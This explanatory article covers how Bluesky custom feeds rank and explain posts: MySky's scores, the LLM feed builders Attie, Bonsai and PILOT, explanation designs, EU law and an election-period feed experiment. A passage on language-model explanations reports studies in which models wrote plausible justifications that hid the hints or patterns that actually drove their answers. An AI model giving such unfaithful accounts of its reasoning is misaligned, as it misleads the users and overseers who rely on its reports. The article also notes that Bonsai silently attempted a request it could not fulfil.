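The model has two halves, called towers. One converts a user's history into a list of numbers, and the other converts a post into a list of the same length. Training on past behaviour adjusts both towers until the lists match well for posts the user engaged with and badly for other posts. In a toy version with two numbers per list, one for birds and one for politics, Ben's list might be (0.9, 0.1), a post about herons (0.8, 0) and a post about an election (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results gives 0.72 for the herons and 0.18 for the election, so the model predicts that Ben is more likely to engage with the heron post. Real models use much longer lists, and their numbers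 rarely have such clear meanings.

This design is fast because a post's numbers are the same for every reader, so the server can calculate them once, store them and compare them with the numbers of thousands of users. If the post half of a model uses the post's text, it can also score a post that nobody has liked yet, which For You cannot do.

Training a ranking model requires examples of posts that people ignored as well as posts they liked. Adam Wiggins, who built a personal Bluesky feed with a small model of past interactions, describes the negative examples as things people have "probably seen, but not interacted with". A developer who relies on the firehose has to guess what people saw. If a user was asleep when a post about herons appeared, the model may count the lack of a response as a lack of interest in herons.

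MySky's other score measures constructiveness. According to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect raise this score, while scapegoating, generalisation, moral outrage and toxicity lower it. An angry post can still score well if it helps people understand each other across a disagreement. The score uses text classifiers from Perspective, a service by Google's Jigsaw unit. The project's founders chose to score constructiveness partly because of experiments on political hostility.

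MySky combines the two scores with weights that the user can change. Suppose post X scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, and post Y scores 0.4 and 0.7. With the default of equal weights:

- X: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50
- Y: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55

Y comes first. If the user moves the weights to 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness:

- X: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68
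- Y: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46

X now ranks first. The order changes when the weight on engagement passes about 0.56, so a small change from the default is enough to reorder these two posts, but it would not be enough for most pairs.

Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence, because a score's influence also depends on how widely it varies. If the engagement scores of most candidates were between 0 and 0.1 while their constructiveness scores ranged from 0 to 1, constructiveness would determine nearly the whole order even with both sliders at 0.5. Users can find the right position by trial and error, but they cannot tell from the slider values how much each score contributes.

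Finally, MySky penalises repeated authors and repeated topics. Suppose one author's posts score 0.60, 0.58 and 0.56, and another author's only post scores 0.50. If the penalty were 0.1 for each earlier post by the same author, the first author's scores would become 0.60, 0.48 and 0.36, and the other author's post would move from fourth place to second. The topic penalty works the same way when one news story dominates. The panel also has a slider for political content, and MySky can show users how each of these factors affected a post's position.

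Users therefore control far more in MySky than in a keyword feed or For You, but they can change what "constructive" means only by running their own version of the code. Tech and Social Cohesion point out that the divisions that matter differ between Philadelphia, Lagos and Karachi, so posts that bring people together in one place may not do so in another. A classifier that uses only a post's text cannot account for this. The project team hopes eventually to look at who responds well to a post and where those people are in the network.

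Another developer could replace the score sooner, because the MySky project publishes its code and lets outside programs use its services. In *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, Stray (2026) invites others to "steal our algorithm".

### Feeds described in plain language

Sliders can adjust only what their designers thought of, and keyword filters often fail to match what a person means. One Bluesky user had muted 30 keywords to avoid politics and still saw political posts. With a newer kind of tool, users describe the feed they want in a sentence or two, and the tool gives the description to a large language model.

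Bluesky announced its own version, Attie, in March 2026, as a separate app by a team under Graber, who had recently stepped down as chief executive. The AI Economy's *Bluesky Thinks AI Can Fix What Platforms Broke on Social Media* gives the sample request "show me electronic music and experimental sound from people in my network". Attie also uses what the user has liked and written about on Bluesky and related apps. At launch, users could not pick sources by hand. Attie runs on Claude, Anthropic's language model, according to TechCentral.ie's *Bluesky helps users customise social media feeds with AI assistant* (2026).

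Tangermann thought that the vast majority of users disliked Attie (*Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI*, 2026), although people who post about a new product are not a representative sample. In October a developer of open-source AI tools complained in half baked's *thoughts on attie* (2026) that the interface had been bad since March and that Attie was the wrong thing for Bluesky to build. By then, feeds were only part of what Attie did. Bluesky added a search mode for exploring trends and communities in July (Begeek, *Avec Attie, Bluesky veut aider les utilisateurs à comprendre le web social*, 2026), and polls, quizzes and small games in October (Mitchell, *Bluesky's Attie AI Now Lets Anyone Build Games and Sites*, 2026).

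Descriptions of research systems give more detail on how a request becomes a ranking. Some systems use a language model to score each post against the request, while others use one to write rules that ordinary software then applies.

#### Scoring each post

El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) built Bonsai, a system that scores posts. One participant asked for film festival news, film critics, artists' experiences and experimental films. From a request like this, a language model proposes sources, such as accounts, hashtags, searches and existing custom feeds, and lists what to include and what to limit. The user can edit all of this before Bonsai collects any posts.

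Bonsai then gathers up to 100 posts from each source, none more than 96 hours old, and the language model gives each a score for relevance:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 8–10 | Strongly prefer |
| 5–7 | Prefer |
| 3–4 | The request does not mention it |
| 1–2 | Show less often |
| 0 | Never show |

Bonsai removes posts with a score of 0, so the same step filters and scores. It then ranks the remaining posts separately by relevance, recency and popularity. For popularity, a repost counts as three likes and a reply as two. Each post earns points for its place in each ranking, and the user picks a preset, such as "Focused" or "Trending", that determines how much each ranking counts towards the post's total. Because points depend on place, a post with 50,000 likes earns no more for popularity than a post that ranks first in another list with 500.

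*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found it better to separate filtering from scoring. When one instruction combined both, the language model gave high scores to posts on forbidden topics if the posts were good in other ways. For example, a user who wanted cheerful, accessible science but no human biology might get a cheerful, accessible post about surgery. The paper's system first removes irrelevant and unwanted posts, then rates the rest for quality.

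#### Writing rules

In the second version of PILOT, a language model turns a request into rules that the user can check, change or reject. It also suggests topic labels for posts, so a rule can cover a subject without listing every word for it. A fixed formula, rather than the model, scores and reorders posts, and it always gives the same result for the same rules and posts.

Scoring can handle requests that are hard to write as rules, such as one Bonsai participant's wish to avoid "outrage-farming content". But the language model must process every candidate post, and El Malki and colleagues doubt that a large platform could afford this. They suggest using language models to infer what users want and cheaper software to do most of the ranking. Rules let users see exactly why a post was excluded and correct any mistake, but preferences that the rules and labels cannot express have no effect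 on the feed.

#### What happened when people tried them

El Malki and colleagues had 15 people, all but one of them academics, use Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025. Seven reviewers checked posts from 14 randomly chosen feeds against the users' written requests. They judged 70% relevant and 16% not relevant, and thought Bonsai should have excluded another 7%. Bonsai used GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced, so a similar system would probably do better now. The reviewers also judged posts against the words of a request, and a post can match those words without being one the user wants.

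Participants liked how quickly they could start. One who had built feeds with other tools estimated that Bonsai did in five minutes what would otherwise have taken hours. Several were glad that their likes no longer affected what they saw. They could like a colleague's post to be supportive without getting more posts on the same subject.

Fewer of them wanted to keep improving their feeds. Four put in significant effort and thought it worthwhile, and five made small changes and stopped when the feed was good enough. The first feed disappointed the other six, who either gave up or started a different one. One of these six had asked for people nearby. Bonsai had no data on where anyone lived, but it tried to fulfil the request anyway and did not explain the problem.

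Participants found some preferences hard to write down. One wanted posts that suited their sense of humour but could not describe it. Another wanted to see less about a war that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through the war. A user of an ordinary engagement feed can scroll past such posts without having to admit to the preference.

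Popowski and colleagues think this "articulation gap" is a major reason why custom feeds are not more common. People ask for "funny posts" or "important news" without foreseeing the decisions these requests leave open, such as how much sarcasm to allow. The researchers' solution is an interview in which a language model asks the user what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, and then what makes a post good or bad, with examples at each step. One person began by asking for unbiased, well-sourced news. After the interview, the description specified American news, links to sources, a calm tone and a lower score for posts with too many statistics.

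They tested this with 400 Americans, most or all of whom regularly used X. Everyone first wrote a description without help. Half then did the interview, and the other half wrote a second description after reading a list of things to consider that resembled the interviewer's instructions. Each person compared the top 20 posts from their two feeds side by side.

Of those who did the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced, 29% preferred the feed from their first attempt and 23% had no preference. Opinion was almost evenly split in the other group, which made a second attempt with a list of hints, so the conversation itself seems to have helped. Participants did not find the interview significantly more tiring or frustrating.

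These results are encouraging but limited. Fewer than half of the people who did the interview preferred the feed it produced. The posts came from a fixed collection of 20,000, and participants judged each feed once, in a paid session of about 40 minutes. The study did not test how well a feed would suit them over a month of use, as their interests changed and the description went out of date.

Goyal and colleagues looked more closely at corrections by having ten people try three versions of PILOT. The simplest had only buttons for reacting to a post, the next added filters and written requests, and the fullest also had weights, topic labels and a history that let users undo changes. Several participants found a simpler version more demanding than one with more controls. A button records that someone disliked a post but not why. Someone who rejects a rude post about cycling, for example,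 may object to the rudeness and still want more posts about cycling. Seven of the ten participants saw the system guess their reason wrongly.

When participants had every control available, they reacted to posts as they read and later opened the list of stored preferences to fix mistakes. Goyal and colleagues call the resulting problem "preference debt". Each reaction takes a second, but the rules pile up, interact and stop matching what the user wants, and someone eventually has to correct them.

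A Bonsai participant who was happy with the written filters still did not want to edit them all the time: "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control". The participant suggested combining written instructions with what the system could learn from behaviour. MySky plans something similar. In September 2026 Stray wrote that MySky would soon add a language-model score, based on the user's own description, to the engagement and constructiveness scores. Users could then write down the preferences they can explain, and the system could infer the rest from their likes.

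## How a feed explains why a post was shown

People who move a slider or press "show less" need some idea of how the ranking algorithm will respond. A feed-level explanation, which can be a short description, a settings panel or published code, describes how a feed works in general. A post-level explanation, often labelled "Why am I seeing this?", gives the reason one post appeared for one user.

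A general description may be enough to explain why a simple feed showed a post. If Ben sees a post about a chess match in the goblin feed, he can check it for the feed's four keywords and find "chaos". He can't do this with For You, because it selects posts using the likes of people he has never heard of. Personalised feeds therefore need explanations for individual posts more than simple feeds do.

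Either kind of explanation can be clear and convincing but wrong. An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that put the post in the feed.

### Explaining the whole feed

The standard place to explain a custom feed as a whole is its description, which Bluesky shows with the feed's name and picture. The description is optional, according to docs.rs' *atrium-api 0.25.8*, a programming library generated from the protocol's definitions.

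Zhou and colleagues report that the vast majority of custom feeds give little or no indication of how they work. They reached this view after trying to classify feeds automatically, using a language model to infer each feed's rules from its description and up to 500 recent posts. They could not draw meaningful conclusions from the results. Many neglected feeds had no description or few recent posts. Their claim about the vast majority is an observation, as they did not count how many feeds explain how they work.

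For You sums up its method in one sentence, and the questions and answers on For You's *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky* fill in what this leaves out:

- The feed ignores blocks and mutes. Someone who blocks account after account to get rid of a topic is sending a signal that the algorithm never receives.
- It also ignores whom the user follows, and uses only likes and reposts.
- "Show less" disconnects the user from the people who liked that post, so their likes count for less in future. "Show more" has the same effect as a like.
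- Posts with no likes can appear because the algorithm treats authors as having liked their own posts.

These answers are more useful than a longer account of the mathematics because they link a user's actions to what the feed shows next.

MySky's settings panel is a feed-level explanation and a set of controls at the same time.

The most exact explanation of a feed is its rule, in a form that other people can run. Devin Gaffney, later a founder of Graze, proposed a standard format for such rules. His *Building Transparent Algorithmic Filters in AT Protocol with Sky Feeder* gives the example of a feed of all posts by members of a Taylor Swift fan list, which takes only a few lines. A second example selects a post from an account that a certain user follows if a classifier gives the post at least a 95% probability of sounding like dril, an account known for absurd jokes. The file for this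 feed names the model that processes the text and links to the classifier's training examples, so anyone can rebuild the classifier and check its output, but the file doesn't explain why the classifier gave a particular joke a probability of 96%.

SkyFeed stored feeds' configurations in their public declaration records, according to AT Protocol's *Lexicons, Pinned Posts, and Interoperability*. If it did this for all the feeds it hosted, the rules of most custom feeds were technically public in 2024. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some tools publish the full definition of every feed they host, but still conclude that most feeds expose nothing. The two accounts are consistent if that conclusion is about what ordinary users see, since few people reading a feed in Bluesky's app would think to inspect its record.

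Few users would understand a feed's published rule, even if it accurately described how the feed selects posts. Some of the operators whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed admitted that they did not know exactly how their own regular expressions worked, and one changed the settings as little as possible.

Publishing a feed's rules also makes its operator more accountable. One operator turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another worried that somebody could buy a popular feed and use it to push an agenda, and "no one would ever know". Users would eventually notice a complete change of subject, but they would be much less likely to notice if a new owner of a news feed removed two newspapers from its sources. A public list of sources would let people check for such changes.

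However, a public rule shows spammers which words to use. Greensky, the climate feed, publishes its keywords but accepts posts only from people on its list, so a spammer who learns the keywords still has to get onto the list. A feed open to everybody lacks this protection. Zhou and colleagues suggest that open feeds should show examples of posts they include and posts they leave out, without giving the exact rule. The examples would help someone decide whether to pin a feed, but they would be a weaker check on a dishonest operator, who could choose which ones to show.

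### Four explanations of one post

MySky's "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel covers the three stages of ranking. According to AT Protocol, it shows where each post came from and how the ranking and diversity components affected its position.

Post Y from the earlier MySky example can illustrate what such a panel might contain, along with two other forms of explanation. It scored 0.4 for predicted engagement and 0.7 for constructiveness. With equal weights its total was 0.55, which put it just above post X at 0.50. Four explanations of its place, in invented wording, are:

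| Form | What Ben might read |
|---|---|
| Source | An account you follow liked this post. |
| Score breakdown | Engagement contributed 0.20 and constructiveness 0.35, for a total of 0.55. |
| Shared likes | You and Mia both liked a post about bread ovens, and Mia also liked this post. |
| Settings change | If you raised the engagement weight from 0.50 to 0.56 and lowered constructiveness to 0.44, post X would rank above this one. |

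#### Source

The source is the easiest of these to get right, because the server can record where it found each post. But the source explains only how Y became a candidate. Hundreds of other posts from the same source may have ranked too low for Ben to see.

An explanation can also be incomplete. Suppose post Y was popular across the network and someone Ben follows had also liked it. If the panel mentions only the like, Ben might set the weight for such likes to zero and be surprised when Y still appears.

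#### Score breakdown

The breakdown in the example gives the exact weights, but it does not explain why the model predicted 0.4, because the lists of numbers behind that prediction rarely have a clear meaning. The constructiveness score has the same problem because it comes from a text classifier.

The numbers are also easy to misread. Ben might conclude that constructiveness mattered most because 0.35 is larger than 0.20. But if every candidate had scored 0.7 for constructiveness, each total would include the same 0.35 and it would have no effect on the order. Whether a component mattered depends on how Y compares with other posts:

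| | Post Y | Post X | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Constructiveness | 0.35 | 0.10 | +0.25 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.05 |

Y ranks above X because its advantage in constructiveness is slightly larger than its disadvantage in engagement. This comparison answers Ben's question better than Y's own scores do, but he would need a separate one for every pair of posts.

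A penalty also depends on other posts in the feed. If Y lost 0.1 because its author already had a post higher up, its total would fall to 0.45, below X's. A faithful breakdown has to include that −0.10 and, ideally, a link to the post that caused it.

#### Shared likes

For You has an Explain page where a user can enter the address of a post and see the likes that led to it. The explanation can be exact because the algorithm follows paths from the user's likes to other people and on to new posts, and a path would not exist without the like it starts from.

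A single path may still explain only a small part of why a post was shown. For You adds up many paths and then adjusts the total for the post's age and popularity, so a post with forty paths would probably appear even if Ben had never liked the post about bread ovens.

A full path also names Mia. Her likes are public, but few people expect a stranger to see their name given as the reason for a recommendation. An explanation can avoid this by listing only the user's own likes, which is how For You describes its page. This hides Mia's name, but Ben then learns only half of each path. A stranger could also examine Ben's likes through the test page, which has a box for asking why For You recommends a post.

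The same sentence about Mia would be false on MySky, even if all the likes in it were real. MySky's engagement model compares lists of numbers and does not search for people who share a like with Ben. Mia's behaviour may have slightly influenced the model during training, but the ranking did not connect the bread ovens to post Y through her. Ben could not tell from the explanation that it was false.

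#### Settings change

The fourth form gives Ben something he can do. To find the change, let *w* be the weight on engagement and 1 − *w* the weight on constructiveness. The scores are:

- X: 0.8*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.2 + 0.6*w*
- Y: 0.4*w* + 0.7(1 − *w*) = 0.7 − 0.3*w*

X and Y have equal scores when 0.9*w* = 0.5, so *w* is about 0.556. When *w* is 0.56, X scores 0.536 and Y scores 0.532, so X comes first.

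This is exact as long as the scores, candidates and penalties stay the same. But "the smallest change" depends on how the sliders work. If Ben could move each one separately, he could leave engagement at 0.50 and lower constructiveness to just under 0.40, or leave constructiveness alone and raise engagement to just over 0.625. All three changes have the same effect on these two posts.

Ben might also fix the wrong problem. If he dislikes Y because the classifier misclassified a pompous post as constructive, changing the weights will reorder his whole feed without correcting that error. Choosing "Show less" might be a better response.

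#### Posts that never appeared

All four explanations start from a post that Ben has seen. A user may also want to know why a post is missing, which a feed generator can only partly explain because Bluesky's app removes some posts after the generator has returned its list. For You has a page that shows recommendations the user's app filtered out or hid. It also offers a companion feed called Rewind for finding posts that disappeared after a refresh, which helps users get the address they need to look up a post in Explain.

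### Reasons written by a language model

A language model could turn any of these explanations into a friendlier sentence, such as "You enjoy thoughtful posts about wildlife." This would be easier for most people to read than a score breakdown, but harder to check.

A model that describes another program's ranking has only the information about it that the developer provides. If it receives Y's text, Ben's likes and the score 0.4, but not how the ranking program calculated that score, its explanation is a guess. If the guess is that Y scored 0.4 because of Ben's wildlife likes, one way to test it is to remove those likes and calculate the score again. If the score is still 0.4, those likes were not the reason for it.

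Even the model that scored a post, such as the language model MySky plans to use, may not explain the score accurately. In experiments on other tasks, reported in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications that did not mention the pattern.

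In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in newer systems. They slipped hints about the answer into questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Much stronger models have since replaced both, and neither study tested feeds. But both studies show that a model's account of its decision can leave out what caused it, so anyone running a feed that relied on such accounts would need to test them.

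A safer design is to fill a fixed sentence with recorded values, such as "This post came from [source] and scored [number] for constructiveness." The explanation is duller, but it can't contain a made-up reason for showing the post.

### The missing field for a reason

Bluesky's app could show explanations next to posts if feed generators had a standard way to send them. They don't. The reply as a whole has no place for an explanation, according to pub.dev, and the definitions on docs.rs allow only three things for each post in the list. With made-up values, an entry might look like this:

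```
{
  "post": "at://did:example:carol/app.bsky.feed.post/111",
  "reason": {
    "$type": "app.bsky.feed.defs#skeletonReasonRepost",
    "repost": "at://did:example:dev/app.bsky.feed.repost/222"
  },
  "feedContext": "source=liked-by-follows;eng=0.20;con=0.35"
}
```

The `reason` field has only two permitted values, one for a repost and one for a pinned post. For a repost, the app can show who reposted it. The field has no value for a post chosen because the user liked similar posts or because it contains a particular word.

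The `feedContext` field accepts any text. The app receives this text and can send it back to the feed generator with the user's reactions, which helps an operator identify which part of an algorithm selected a post that people disliked. An operator could write a readable reason in the field, but the definition does not describe it as text for users, so an app that displayed it would show internal codes from one feed and sentences from another.

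Developers could add their own field. To avoid clashes, the protocol's team recommends a long, distinctive name for any field added to a record, but it doesn't consider the practice reliable or responsible in the long run. A new field would also be useless until apps agreed to display it.

For this reason, the best explanations on Bluesky are outside the normal feed screen. MySky users open its controls through a link at the top of the feed. For You users have to copy a post's address and paste it into a website. People who are only mildly curious about a post will probably not bother.

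A standard text field would be technically simple, but it would let any operator put words next to somebody else's post, and some would use it for advertising or insults. A fixed list of reasons, such as "keyword match" or "liked by people with similar likes", would be safer and easier to translate, although it could not include a score breakdown like MySky's.

### Whether the published code is the code that runs

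MySky publishes the code for collecting and indexing posts, its engagement models and its feed definitions, so a programmer can check whether the formula matches the settings panel. But this does not prove that MySky's server runs the published code. AT Protocol lets the operator of a feed generator use any method to produce the list of posts, and the generator's reply does not show which program produced it. An operator could forget to publish an update or deliberately run different code.

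One way to check a feed is to run its published rules independently and compare the results. This is practical for a keyword feed, because the posts are public and the rule always gives the same result. It is much harder for MySky, because the full system has to process every post on the network, which costs thousands of dollars a month. Stray also promises open data only "within the limits of privacy", so an outsider may not have the same information about users that MySky does.

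Users can do an easier test with the panel. If Ben raises the engagement weight to 0.8, as in the earlier example, X should move above Y unless a penalty or a new set of candidates changes the result. If the order repeatedly fails to match the numbers in the panel, something is wrong with the explanation. If it does match, Ben knows that the weights work as described, but not whether MySky describes the engagement prediction accurately.

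For You's code is closed, and Spacecowboy has no immediate plans to publish it. Connected Places' *atproto news you might've missed last month* (2025) still praised the feed as an example of feeds that are "fully decypherable and open", mainly because people could experiment with its settings on the test page. Graze's personalisation engine and a feed by Eurosky, both inspired by For You, are open source, but their code does not show what For You does on Spacecowboy's computer.

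In practice, For You still explains individual posts better than most feeds with public rules, because users can understand why a post appeared more easily from a list of their own likes than from source code. However, a researcher who suspects the operator of secretly promoting certain accounts needs the code and some way to confirm that the feed is running it.

### What explanations do for users

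Researchers ran most experiments on explanations on other systems, and some are quite old. The experiments suggest that explanations make people more aware of an algorithm, but have a less predictable effect on trust and on how well people judge the results.

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) studied 40 Facebook users in *"I Always Assumed That I Wasn't Really That Close to [Her]"*. Twenty-five of them did not know that an algorithm selected the posts in their feed. The researchers showed all the participants a tool that compared the posts Facebook had displayed with all the posts by their friends. Some were upset at first, having assumed that friends had stopped posting or were hiding things from them. Two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with Facebook as before, but they used it more actively and felt more in control. The study had no comparison group, so other things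 may have contributed to the change. The tool gave no reasons for individual posts. It showed what the feed had left out, much like the examples that Zhou and colleagues propose.

In *Explanations as Mechanisms for Supporting Algorithmic Transparency* (2018), Rader, Cotter and Cho tested written explanations of Facebook's feed in an online experiment. All the explanations made people more aware of how the system worked and helped them judge whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. They were less useful for judging whether the feed's output was correct. That makes sense for a feed-level explanation, since someone can know that Facebook considers friendships and past clicks without knowing whether it made a sensible choice about a particular post.

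More detail does not always increase trust. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, gave 103 students different amounts of explanation for a grade that an algorithm had adjusted. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of the procedure. When they also received the underlying numbers, the benefit disappeared. People care more about a course grade than a post in a feed, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason to test whether a score breakdown reassures users.

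Trust is also a poor measure of an explanation's quality. In *Explaining Recommendations* (Bilgic and Mooney, 2005), 34 people rated recommended books, first from an explanation and again after looking at the book itself. A chart of how similar readers had rated the book led people to overestimate it. A list of important words from the book helped them judge more accurately whether they would like it. A feed operator who kept whichever explanation got the most clicks might well choose the misleading one.

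Audits test whether a platform's explanations are true. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues examined Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" explanations for advertisements. They bought advertisements aimed at volunteers, so they could compare the real targeting criteria with the explanations the volunteers received. Facebook showed at most one of the characteristics an advertiser had chosen, and it tended to pick the most common. An advertiser could therefore target people by a sensitive interest and hide this by adding a very common characteristic, which Facebook would show instead. Some explanations also suggested criteria that the advertiser had never used.

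In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) used automated accounts to check the reasons TikTok gives for recommending videos. They controlled everything the accounts did, so they could recognise false reasons. TikTok sometimes said it had recommended a video because the account had commented on similar ones, when the account had never commented on anything.

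The same method would work on Bluesky with little effort. A researcher could create an account, like ten posts and compare For You's explanations with those likes. With MySky, the researcher could check whether a post that supposedly came from a followed account really did.

Recent trials of two feed-building tools, PILOT and Bonsai, add some evidence about control. PILOT's users could correct its wrong guesses in the versions that displayed the stored preferences, whereas the Bonsai user who asked for people nearby could not see what had gone wrong. Both studies were small and tested whole systems, so they can't isolate the effect of an explanation. Zhou and colleagues did not ask readers what they understood about their feeds.

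### What European law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms in general since February 2024, requires an explanation of the feed as a whole. A platform that uses a recommender system must set out the system's main parameters in plain language in its terms and conditions. It must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change those parameters. If there are several options for ordering posts, users must be able to switch between them at any time, in the part of the interface where the ranking appears.

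MySky's panel does far more than Article 27 requires. A platform could comply with a paragraph in a long legal document, and it does not have to provide a "Why am I seeing this?" button for ordinary posts. Article 26 is stricter about advertising and requires platforms to let users reach information about the main targeting criteria directly from each advertisement.

Companies with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million are exempt from both articles. The exemption does not apply to services that the European Commission has designated as very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and must also meet the requirements of Article 38.

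It is unclear who would owe the explanation for a custom feed. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and makes it available to the public. Alice's server returns a list of identifiers, while other servers store the posts and the app displays them. So she is probably not running an online platform, and if she were, she would almost certainly be small enough to be exempt. The same applies to Spacecowboy, despite For You's popularity.

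The duty to explain might instead fall on the company behind the app, which for most people is Bluesky. The act describes a recommender system as one that a platform uses to suggest or prioritise information in its own interface. Goblin posts appear in Bluesky's interface, so one could argue that Bluesky has to explain their order once the company is too large for the exemption. But Bluesky did not write the algorithm and receives only its output. To comply, it would have to make operators supply an explanation, which it could not reliably check.

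On a narrower reading of the law, Bluesky uses only its own algorithms, such as Discover, and custom feeds are alternatives that the user has chosen. Bluesky would then have to explain Discover and make it easy to switch feeds, and the row of pinned feeds already makes switching easy. This reading better fits how the system works, but under it a user could move from a default feed that Bluesky must explain to a custom feed that nobody is legally required to explain.

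## What changing the ranking does to users

Users can't learn from a settings panel how a ranking will affect them over weeks or months. To find out, researchers randomly assign people to different feeds and compare the groups. Random assignment should make the groups similar at the start, so a clear difference between them at the end probably comes from the feeds.

Researchers outside the big platforms have rarely had full control over the rankings they study. On Bluesky they can build every feed they compare, and on Facebook, Reddit and X they can rearrange posts with browser extensions.

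### Three feeds on Bluesky

Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, enrolled 2,000 active Bluesky users, all US citizens who identified as Democrats or Republicans. For eight weeks around the November 2024 presidential election, each participant used one of three custom feeds as their default. They had to log in twice a day, post or react to something at least three times a week, and fill in a weekly survey. The researchers did not explain how the feeds worked until the end.

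The engagement feed took its candidates from the posts with the most engagement across the whole network over the past day and week. It then favoured those similar to posts the user had engaged with before.

The control was a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. According to the study's supplement, it drew on a sample of posts from the whole network, unlike Bluesky's usual feed of followed accounts. The two feeds therefore differed in which posts they could show as well as in how they ordered them.

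The third feed, called "diversified extremity", treated non-political posts exactly as the engagement feed did. It started from the engagement ranking for political posts too, but made three changes:

- It lowered posts by anyone who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, which is roughly the most active 1% of users.
- It lowered posts that were likely to be toxic.
- It raised posts that were likely to be constructive.

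Brady and colleagues expected these changes to reduce the influence of the most extreme partisans, because earlier research had found that these people post the most and write most of the toxic political content. But the feed does not measure how extreme an account is, so a moderate journalist who posts about politics ten times in a day gets the same penalty.

The supplement gives the formula from a pilot, which did not yet include the penalty for frequent posters. If *T* is the probability that a post is toxic and *C* the probability that it is constructive, the score is:

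score = ln(likes) × (0.965*T* + 1.02*C*) ÷ (*T* + *C*)

One of the supplement's sample posts, an insult aimed at a journalist, has *T* = 0.823 and *C* = 0.146. Another, an argument for a basic income, has *T* = 0.015 and *C* = 0.743. If the argument has 400 likes, it scores 6.10. The insult needs about 530 likes, or about a third more, to reach the same score, so the formula's correction is fairly gentle.

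In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady said the team was not making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself". That fits the penalty for frequent posters, but penalising toxic posts is a decision about content. The experiment tested all three changes together, so its results can't separate the effect of penalising frequent posters from that of penalising toxic posts.

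#### What people saw

The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content the most. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) puts the increase over the chronological feed at roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight reports a 57.3% increase after the election for political posts alone, so the 80% probably describes outrage. An increase of 57.3% would take a feed from 25 political posts in every 100 to about 39.

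The diversified extremity feed showed fewer toxic, moral, negative and political posts than the engagement feed, before and after the election. It still contained more moral and emotional material than Bluesky as a whole.

Toxicity also varied with where the candidate posts came from. At the peak, 15.8% of posts from outside participants' own networks were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from inside them. A feed that searches the whole network for popular posts therefore starts with a more toxic pool of posts to rank.

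The diversified extremity feed showed slightly less constructive content than the engagement feed, although its formula was designed to promote such content. Brady and colleagues found two likely reasons. About 10% of the posts classified as constructive also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement feed amplified. Frequent posters also wrote more constructive posts on average, as well as more toxic ones, so the penalty on them removed some of both.

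This matters to anyone who builds a feed from several scores, because a rule meant to serve one goal can undo the effect of another. The pilot had not revealed the problem. It compared only the top 250 posts of each simulated feed, where the diversified extremity feed had about three more constructive posts than the engagement feed.

#### What people believed

Unexpectedly, people using the engagement feed rated other users' tolerance of toxic political posts about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale than people using the chronological feed did. This was an underestimate compared with what participants themselves considered acceptable. Brady's explanation is that toxic posts attract angry replies, and people who see those replies conclude that their network disapproves.

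The diversified extremity feed moved this estimate back up by 3.4 points before the election. The difference afterwards was 3.1 points, which just missed statistical significance. A more accurate view of other people here meant believing that they were more tolerant of toxic posts, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

People on every feed greatly overestimated the share of Bluesky posts that were toxic, which was 6% according to Kellogg Insight. Before the election, the chronological group's guesses were roughly 33 percentage points too high. The engagement group saw more toxic posts but guessed about 4 points lower than the chronological group, and this difference disappeared after the election. Compared with the engagement feed, the diversified extremity feed did not significantly change people's guesses about how common toxic, political or emotional posts were.

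The engagement feed also made participants think that people in their network disliked the other party more, particularly after the election. Participants' own opinions on six issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control, differed between the feeds by about one point or less on a 100-point scale, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

#### What people enjoyed and did

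After the election, people on the diversified extremity feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people on the engagement feed did. The researchers measured enjoyment by asking how far participants agreed with statements such as "I look forward to engaging with content on BlueSky". This outcome was exploratory, so it is less secure than a result predicted in advance, but it is still direct evidence that a ranking designed by outsiders can please people more than one designed to maximise engagement.

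The feed people had did not significantly affect whether they liked, shared, replied to or wrote moral, emotional, political or toxic posts. People seldom engaged with such posts on any feed, so the experiment could detect only large changes. For most kinds of content, Brady and colleagues could rule out only falls of more than about 50–70% and rises of more than about 100–175%, so they could have missed a feed that made people share a third more angry posts.

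Participants logged in about equally often on all three feeds. The researchers suggest that a platform could therefore reduce divisive content without losing activity. The login counts are weak evidence for this, because participants had agreed to log in twice a day whatever they thought of the feed.

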